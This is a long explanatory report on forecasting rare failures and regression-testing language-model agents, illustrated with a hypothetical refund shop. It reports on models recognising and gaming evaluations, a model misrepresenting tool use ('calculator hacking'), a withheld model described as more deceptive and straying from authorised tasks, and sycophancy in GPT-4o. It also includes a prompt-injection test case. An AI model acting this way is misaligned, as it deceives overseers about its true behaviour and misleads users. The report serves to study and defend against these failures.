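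Their analysis helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. Random noise in the top scores tends to push the forecast up. If the true curve bends, the forecast tends to be too high when scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, and too low when they rise faster. It also tends to be too low when use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In an experiment where a model had to protect a password, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

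If results on common prompts carry little information about rare ones, a better formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that the forecast becomes more accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. They recommend checking the trained model with other measurements too, because it may have learned to score well without becoming safer.

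*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of how often a model will give a harmful response to a particular prompt. The method alters the model's internal numerical values to create an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often. It then samples from that version and corrects for the difference, so a response that the unsafe version generates 100 times as often as the original counts for a hundredth as much. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 responses, all harmless, to rule out a rate that high. Neither approach shows how often users will send that prompt.

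### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use. In each group of traditional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

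Models can recognise a test when asked, and they sometimes also think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that such awareness has already influenced the results of such tests.

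Training can worsen the problem of models recognising tests. In a talk called *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn reported that the share of samples showing test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% on one set of artificial scenarios during the later part of its training. Anthropic found that those scenarios closely resembled ones it had used in training.

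More recent figures are lower but hard to interpret. Forkast reports that in an evaluation by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These figures count only what the models write down, so the newer model may recognise just as many tests but mention them less often.

If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a larger test will not establish how often it fails in real use. Five hundred test cases without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate in recognisable tests, but the rate in real use could be much higher.

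Training on cases like those in a test can also raise a model's score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models in which such training improved the score on one test but not on separate audits. Training a model instead to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. A developer therefore needs some tests that have not influenced training.

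### Tests built from real traffic

OpenAI replays real conversations to make its tests more representative and harder for models to recognise. Williams and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model generates the next response, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The company uses the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after release, and can then compare the forecast with the actual rate. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

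OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were correct in 7 of the 13.

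For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates did change by that much. Developers most need to know about these changes, and replay is useful because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test software and the live service. That is probably fixable, but an operator relying on the forecast would have badly underestimated the problem.

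OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. To measure rarer behaviour, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as the shop did with large refunds. Replay also covers only the next response, and it depends on past conversations resembling future ones, which they may not do when a new model attracts new uses.

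Agents are harder to test this way because their tools change things in the world. If the refund shop replayed last month's conversations with the real refund tool, it would pay customers twice. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model then compared each real session with its simulated counterpart and picked which one was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

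Outsiders rarely have access to a company's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and by 1.75 when based on recent private data. A small shop with little traffic could start with any public conversations about refunds it can find.

### Release thresholds

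A release threshold is a rule, set before testing, for how good the results must be. It should apply to both the measured failure rate and the upper limit on that rate. Suppose the shop will accept a true failure rate of at most 5%. The agent's 20 failures in 400 requests are exactly 5%, but the true rate could easily be 6% or 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the agent could fail on no more than 12 of the 400.

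This rule also rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% would exceed 12 failures about four times in ten. In a test of 1,900 requests at the same level of confidence, the same agent would almost always pass. With a small test, the shop can reject fewer good agents only by accepting more bad ones.

The shop also needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm. It might tolerate a few unnecessary hand-overs to staff but refuse to release an agent that reveals personal data even once in the test. In a staged launch like Utah's, the threshold for relaxing oversight needs to combine a number of patients with a limit on errors, since 20 bad prescriptions among 500 patients would not justify relaxing it.

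Thresholds have stopped at least one major release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

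An agent that strays from its authorised tasks has left its operational envelope, so straying is a sensible reason to hold back a release. The decision does not show that models which pass the same tests are safe, especially if those models can recognise the tests. A developer that reworks a rejected model should test it on new cases as well as the old ones. Otherwise the model may pass because of changes that fit the old cases, and each further attempt gives it another chance to pass by luck.

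## Regression testing when a model is updated

The provider of the refund agent's model will eventually release a new version and announce a date for retiring the old one. Before switching, the shop should check whether the new agent is good enough overall and which requests it gets wrong that the old one handled well.

### Where ordinary regression testing breaks down

After every change to ordinary software, programmers rerun a set of saved tests to check that what worked before still works. Each test has one expected result, so a test that used to pass and now fails points to a bug. This works because the program gives the same output every time it gets the same input, a test can compare that output exactly with the expected one, and the programmers control when the program changes.

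None of this is true of the refund agent. Its replies vary from run to run, many different replies are acceptable, and the provider decides when to retire a model and sometimes changes one without notice.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested five GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI released over 18 months, on labelling online comments as toxic or not, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. At that rate, testers who treated every newly failed case as a bug would record about 44 bugs per update from the shop's 400 saved requests. Random variation does not explain most of the regressions in the study, because in 63.8% of them a model gave the same label in all 20 repeat runs.

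Overall accuracy is too coarse a test. In a set of 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups of similar cases ("slices") and raising an alarm when a group's success rate falls by more than a fixed amount.

The results also depended on the prompt. One update cut accuracy with the simplest prompt from 76.7% to 67.1%, but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. The shop should therefore try adapting its instructions before it decides on a new model, because it may otherwise reject a good one that the old instructions don't suit.

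### Building the regression suite

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes a test suite for an assistant built into clinical research software. The suite combines core workflows, past failures and policy cases, in which the right response is often a refusal. Testers turn each successful attack they find into a permanent test. The team also reruns the suite after a large change to the documents the assistant searches, even if nothing else has changed.

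A suite for the refund agent might contain cases like these:

| Part of the suite | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Core workflow | A $35 mug arrived broken 12 days ago | $35 goes back to the original card |
| Edge of the envelope | A $200 order, delivered 89 days ago | The agent treats the request as eligible |
| Past failure | The order lookup times out | The agent hands over and does not say that the order doesn't exist |
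| Policy case | A customer asks about a neighbour's order | The agent refuses and reveals nothing about it |
| Attack | Text in a photograph tells the agent to pay double | The agent ignores the text |

These rules check the refund record and the facts in the reply, so harmless rewording doesn't count as a failure. Zhou likewise looks for breaches of set constraints and does not require identical text. Where a rule needs judgement, a person or a second model can do the scoring, but the shop must have both versions scored in the same way. If the scoring model changes between the two runs, a difference in scores may come from that change.

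Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests 50 to 200 cases for a test suite that a team runs on every change. In a small experiment, Commey added general-purpose rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5, a small open model. The model's successes rose from 4 to 22 out of 30 at extracting data in a strict format, but fell from 26 to 9 out of 30 at answering questions from supplied documents with citations. A team that tested only data extraction would have kept the rules. The experiment ran each case only once, but the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance.

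An update can make a model worse in ways other than correctness. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared Python code written by older models. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5-turbo at including the declarations and imports its code needed, and code from GPT-4o-mini did up to 80% worse on execution time than code from GPT-4o. The shop should also record the refund agent's cost, response time and share of conversations that go to staff. An agent that makes fewer mistakes only because it hands over twice as many cases may not be an improvement.

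The shop also needs to set aside part of the test suite that nobody looks at while adapting the instructions to the new model. As with tests before a first release, requests that have guided a fix no longer count as fresh evidence, so each further attempt needs new requests. The shop has to run the old version on the new requests too, while that version is still available.

### Comparing two versions request by request

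A negative flip is what researchers call a test item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Testing for negative flips by running each request once with each version produces many false alarms, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on every request, two runs of the same unchanged agent on 400 requests will produce about 400 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 19 negative flips.

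A sounder comparison has five steps.

1. Run every request many times with each version, keeping all the settings the same.
2. Apply Fisher's exact test to each request. This takes the total number of failures as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two versions at least as unevenly. The result is called a p-value.
3. Correct for the number of requests. With 400 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone could produce up to about 20 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 400. It flags that request and all those before it, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged requests to 5%.
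4. Ignore changes too small to matter, for example those of less than 20 percentage points in a request's success rate.
5. Check the whole procedure with a permutation test. For each request, pool the runs from both versions, relabel them "old" and "new" at random, and repeat steps 2 to 4. Doing this 1,000 times shows how many requests the procedure flags when there is no difference to find.

For example, on a request about a gift that arrived broken, the old version might succeed in five runs out of five and the new one in three out of five. If the two versions are equally reliable, the chance that both of the two failures in ten runs fall in the new version's five is 10/45, or 22%. An equally uneven split the other way has the same chance, so the two-sided p-value is 0.44. The drop from 100% to 60% is therefore very weak evidence of a change.

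The shop then runs the request 50 times with each version and gets 45 successes with the old one and 33 with the new. The measured drop is smaller, 24 percentage points instead of 40, but the p-value is 0.007. If this were the only request the shop tested, it would be good evidence of a regression.

A p-value of 0.007 is not enough by itself when 400 requests are tested. The Benjamini–Hochberg method would flag this request only if about 57 requests had p-values at least that low. If the shop had named seven critical requests beforehand, including this one, and tested only those, the limit for the smallest p-value would be 0.05/7, or 0.0071, and the request would just qualify. Five runs per request are far too few for a suite of 400. Even a complete reversal, from five successes to none, has a p-value of 0.008, and Benjamini–Hochberg would flag it only if at least 64 requests reversed like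 that.

Running 400 requests 50 times with both versions takes 40,000 conversations, which is 80 days of the shop's normal traffic. The shop can use fewer conversations by running every request a few times, comparing results for whole groups of requests, and then running the requests that look worse 50 times each. The second stage must use only new runs, because chance partly determined which requests looked worse in the first stage.

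### Regressions behind rising averages

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used these five steps to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, they ran each of 900 public test items 50 times on each model, producing 135,000 responses. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly.

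| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
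| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, some items became reliably better and others reliably worse. Even in the six of nine comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items regressed, which the averages alone would not have shown. The permutation test supports the finding, because randomly relabelled results produced no reliable changes at the 95th percentile in any of the nine comparisons.

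Single runs would have misclassified many of these changes. The nine comparisons contained 202 reliable regressions. When Xu and Wu picked one run at random for each item and model, only 87 of the 202 appeared as negative flips, while 105 showed no change and 10 appeared as improvements. The single runs produced 175 negative flips in total, so only about half of them were reliable regressions.

These percentages are probably higher than the shop would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, since an item that every model always gets right can't show a change. They rejected several well-known tests for this reason. An agent that already succeeds on 95% of its requests has fewer borderline cases. They also finished all the runs of one model before starting the next, so any change in OpenAI's service during those two weeks would appear as a difference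 between models, and the permutation test cannot rule this out.

The instruction-following results depend heavily on the scoring rule. IFBench has a strict score and a loose score, which is calculated after removing superficial differences in format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04, so almost all of the strict score's decline came from these formatting differences.

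Whether this matters depends on the software that receives the output. If the shop's harness rejects a refund call because of a stray character, the customer doesn't get the refund, and the strict score is the relevant one. If the harness can remove the character, the loose score is closer to what customers experience. The shop should calculate both, because a large gap between them means it may be able to fix the problem in its own code. On this test GPT-5.6 Sol also used 36% more tokens per request than GPT-5.5, which a score for correct answers doesn't measure.

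### Reliable change in smaller models

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, April 2026) found that newer versions of small open models did better on some questions and worse on others. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but 21% of the answers changed reliably for Llama and 28% for Qwen. In each case, nearly half of those changes were for the worse. Llama became less accurate in physics and Qwen in law, while both improved in the other three subjects.

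Cacioli compared the Llama results with single runs at temperature zero. The single runs missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, or 42%. They flagged 329 questions, of which 83, or 25%, had not reliably changed. (The abstract gives this 25% as a share of all unchanged questions, but that share is only about 5%.)

"Reliable" is a weaker standard in Cacioli's study than in Xu and Wu's. Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists developed to judge whether a patient's improvement is larger than measurement error. The index divides the change by a standard error. Cacioli used the same standard error for every question in a comparison, so a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as reliable. Even if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their results will differ by at least that much about half the time.

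The study therefore probably overstates how many questions changed, and the share of changes that single runs missed is also uncertain. In its permutation check, the number of Qwen questions that got worse was within the range produced by shuffling the version labels. But many of the changes were too large to be noise. Among the questions the index flagged, the median change was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

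### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Public concern about regressions in language models goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

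The commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". In its own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The model's habitual guess had changed, and testing only primes made this look like a collapse in ability.

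In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on this test, so the March version did better than a fixed guess. The disagreement probably arose because the two tests used different kinds of composites. The commentary left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas about two-thirds of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are divisible by 2 or 5 and so easy to recognise.

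The June version had also stopped working through the problem, although the prompt asked it to, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The commentary distinguishes between what a model can do and what it does in response to a given prompt. A change in behaviour alone is still a regression for the shop if it breaks the refund process, but new instructions may be enough to correct it.

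Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran unedited and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June share was 70%, compared with 52% in March. A regression test that required code to run unedited would therefore have rejected an update that was better at programming.

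Chen and colleagues also ran a simple check that the shop could copy. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. To see how much of this was ordinary variation, they ran each version twice. The answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

### Training a new model to keep old successes

A developer who can train the model can also try to prevent negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) addresses this for image classifiers. The usual measure is the negative flip rate, the number of negative flips divided by the number of test items. If an update raises the refund agent's successes from 380 to 384 out of 400, with 12 requests getting worse and 16 getting better, the negative flip rate is 3% even though the success rate has risen by one percentage point.

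Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, trains the new model to match the old model's predictions, with extra weight on the examples that the old model got right. Without the extra weight, the new model would learn the old model's mistakes as readily as its correct predictions. They reduced negative flips further by using an ensemble (a group of networks that predict jointly) as the old model.

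Ensembles of new models also reduce negative flips, but running several networks takes more compute than running one. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new models into a single model works just as well and takes no extra compute to run.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models. Companies often adapt a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, which they have to retrain when the general model changes. The MUSCLE method then trains the new adapter further. Where the adapter predicts the correct next token, the method pushes it towards the predictions of the ordinary updated model, and where it is wrong, towards those of the old model. The largest reduction in negative flips was 40%, for an update from Llama 1 to Llama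 2 on a multiple-choice test.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases in which the old and new models give different wrong answers. Most earlier work treated these cases as harmless, but a user may have learned to recognise and work around the old model's mistake.

Keeping old successes can cost accuracy. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

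total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the examples the old model got right

A larger λ penalises new errors more heavily. In tests on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, Bansal and colleagues could prevent some new errors with almost no loss of accuracy, but preventing more made the model noticeably less accurate. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adjusted the penalty to individual users and improved this trade-off by about 20% on average, and by much more for a few users.

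An update can lose many of the old model's correct answers unless training penalises such losses. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple hospital-death prediction model on 5,000 examples instead of 200, it performed better overall but kept only 40% of the earlier model's correct answers.

### When people have learned the old system's errors

New errors are especially harmful when people have already learned which of a system's outputs to trust. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI adviser is right 95% of the time and reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the remaining errors are now in the results for elderly patients, which the doctor no longer checks.

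A game tested this idea with paid online workers, who decided whether objects were defective. In each round the AI gave advice, and the player could accept it or work out the answer for no reward. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. The AI was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a hidden rule, such as being wrong about every blue square, which players could learn in order to do well.

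Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better when the update only removed errors, but when it also introduced new ones, they did worse than teams whose AI stayed at 80%, because the players had to learn a new rule.

Real errors seldom follow a rule that simple, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be at work. The refund shop still faces the risk, because its staff may have learned that the agent misjudges photographs but is reliable about dates, and so check only the photographs. If a new version is better with photographs but sometimes miscounts the days, the staff could miss more errors than before. The shop should tell them which kinds of request the new version handles differently, and for a while have them check a sample of the requests they normally trust.

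### Deciding whether to switch

A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to compare a new drug with an existing one, is a better way to decide whether to approve an update than a test for a significant difference. The researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new drug may be, and accept it only if the data rule out anything worse than that. Finding no significant difference is a poor reason to approve an update, because a small test rarely finds one.

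Say the shop will accept a loss of at most two percentage points. If it runs each of *n* requests once with both versions, and *b* requests get worse while *c* get better, the change in the success rate is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

With 12 negative flips and 16 positive ones in 400 requests, the measured change is +1.0 point, give or take 2.6. The true change could be as bad as −1.6, which is within the margin, so the new version passes. With 14 flips each way, the measured change is zero, but the true change could be as bad as −2.6, so the new version fails. To approve a version that is only as good as the old one, the shop would need about 700 requests. It should use sealed requests, because it may have adapted its instructions to the others.

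The shop should also set a margin for each important group of requests, because a gain on small refunds could otherwise hide a loss on large ones. With 100 requests in a group and the same share of flips, the margin of error is about five points, so the shop has to collect more requests of that kind or openly accept a wider margin.

Some failures should block an update even when average scores are good. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes release gates with separate limits for each kind of risk. In its example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, produce valid formatting every time and have no security violations. The refund shop, which refuses to release an agent that reveals personal data even once, would apply the same rule to updates, and it could also block any update that sends money to the wrong card.

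Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their limits by intuition and that strict limits can cause too many false alarms. In their small trial, a database function from one model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but ordinary variation could also explain the result. A veto should therefore apply only to failures so harmful that one is enough to reject the update, and a person should read the conversation to confirm the score. Passing every test doesn't rule out rare failures, so the shop still needs the limits in its refund tool.

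If the new version passes the margins and the vetoes but reliably does worse on some individual requests, someone should read those conversations before the switch. The shop may be able to correct the instructions, or it can send that kind of request to staff.

The next step is a staged release, to find problems the suite missed. Zhou recommends starting with a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives real requests but nobody acts on its output. For the refund agent, the tool would record each proposed payment without making it. Shadow deployment works best for the agent's first reply, because after that the customer is responding to the old version's messages, which may differ from the new version's.

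The shop next runs a limited rollout with stopping rules set beforehand. If the new version gets 5% of conversations, it handles 25 a day, or 350 in two weeks. At the old failure rate of 5%, it would fail in about 17 or 18 of them. A rule to stop at 28 failures would have about a 90% chance of halting an agent whose failure rate had doubled, and about a 1% chance of halting one whose rate had not changed. Staff would have to review all 25 conversations each day, because customers who wrongly receive a refund are unlikely to complain.

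When the stopping rule is met, the shop needs to be able to return to the old version quickly. It should keep the old model, instructions, tools and settings together as one version, since old instructions may not work with a new model. Going back does not recover money already paid, so the first stages should be small.

Rollback also works only while the provider still offers the old model, so the shop should start testing well before the retirement date. If no version passes by then, the shop can look for another provider's model or narrow the agent's envelope. For example, if the agent has become unreliable with gift orders, staff could take those until a later version passes, while the agent handles everything else.

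## Why some regressions pass release tests

An update can pass a company's tests and still make the product worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of such cases, but these are self-reported and cover only the faults that somebody noticed.

### A worse product with the same model

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 about the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes.

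| Change | In effect (2026) | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less delay |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No fault |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No regression |

All three changes were to the harness and left the models' weights unchanged. Companies that used the same models through Anthropic's API, the interface for outside software, were unaffected. Pinning a model version doesn't prevent this kind of regression. The refund shop could cause one just by editing its own instructions.

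Reasoning effort controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Tests showed that medium effort reduced quality somewhat, but Anthropic judged the shorter wait worth the loss and made medium the default. It had misjudged what customers wanted, and users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so after 34 days the company changed it back to high.

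Engineers intended the second change to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later steps. The change was meant to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

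This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran without a pause would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

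The third change was a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests showed no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

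Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the length limits, so users could easily have blamed the new model. But Opus 4.6 showed the same drop, which suggests that the limits caused it. A drop this small is also easy to miss. If the drop was three percentage points, it barely exceeds the 2.6-point margin of error in the shop's comparison of 400 requests.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. It has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence.

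### Faults in part of the traffic

Harness changes leave a record in the product's code, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the servers that ran its models in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the error more frequent, and it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got persistently poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished applying it to its own services on 16 September.

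An average over all requests hides a fault like this. Suppose the refund agent normally fails on 5% of requests, but on 30% of those that reach a faulty server. If 0.8% of requests reach that server, the overall failure rate is 5.2%, which a test of 400 requests could not distinguish from 5%. If 16% reach it, the overall rate is 9%, although the affected requests fail at the same 30% rate in both cases.

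The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. A few people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

A repair exposed the third fault. In December 2024, engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and could rank different tokens as most probable. They added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug.

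The hidden bug made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results at some batch sizes. The bug's behaviour also depended on which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and, after user reports, for Opus 3 on 12 September. It then switched to a slightly slower, exact method.

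Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. The company says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a test scores only the final answer, a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets full marks, even though the user waits longer and may see the error. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where problems occurred. The company now has tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and it said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

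OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using it. Accuracy fell in long sessions where the agent had repeatedly summarised the conversation to free up space. A bug in how the software chose tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

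During the investigation, all of OpenAI's employees used the same setup as customers. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Sixty independent switches have more than a billion billion possible combinations, so removing switches improves reliability far more than trying to test the combinations.

One fault outlasted that investigation. According to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, public releases of Codex deleted settings that other programs use to find their libraries. Some numerical programs then used much slower methods without giving an error. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The deletion happened only in release versions, before any diagnostic tool had loaded. The fault lasted 100 days, from 1 October 2025 until OpenAI accepted a fix on 9 January 2026. Fitch's account is partly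 an advertisement to recruiters, but it quotes Codex's release notes, which thank Fitch for the investigation.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

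The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had first explained the problem by saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

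A modest change in the mix of rewards can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.63. At 70%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.65. Training starts to favour flattery when the main reward's weight falls below 75%.

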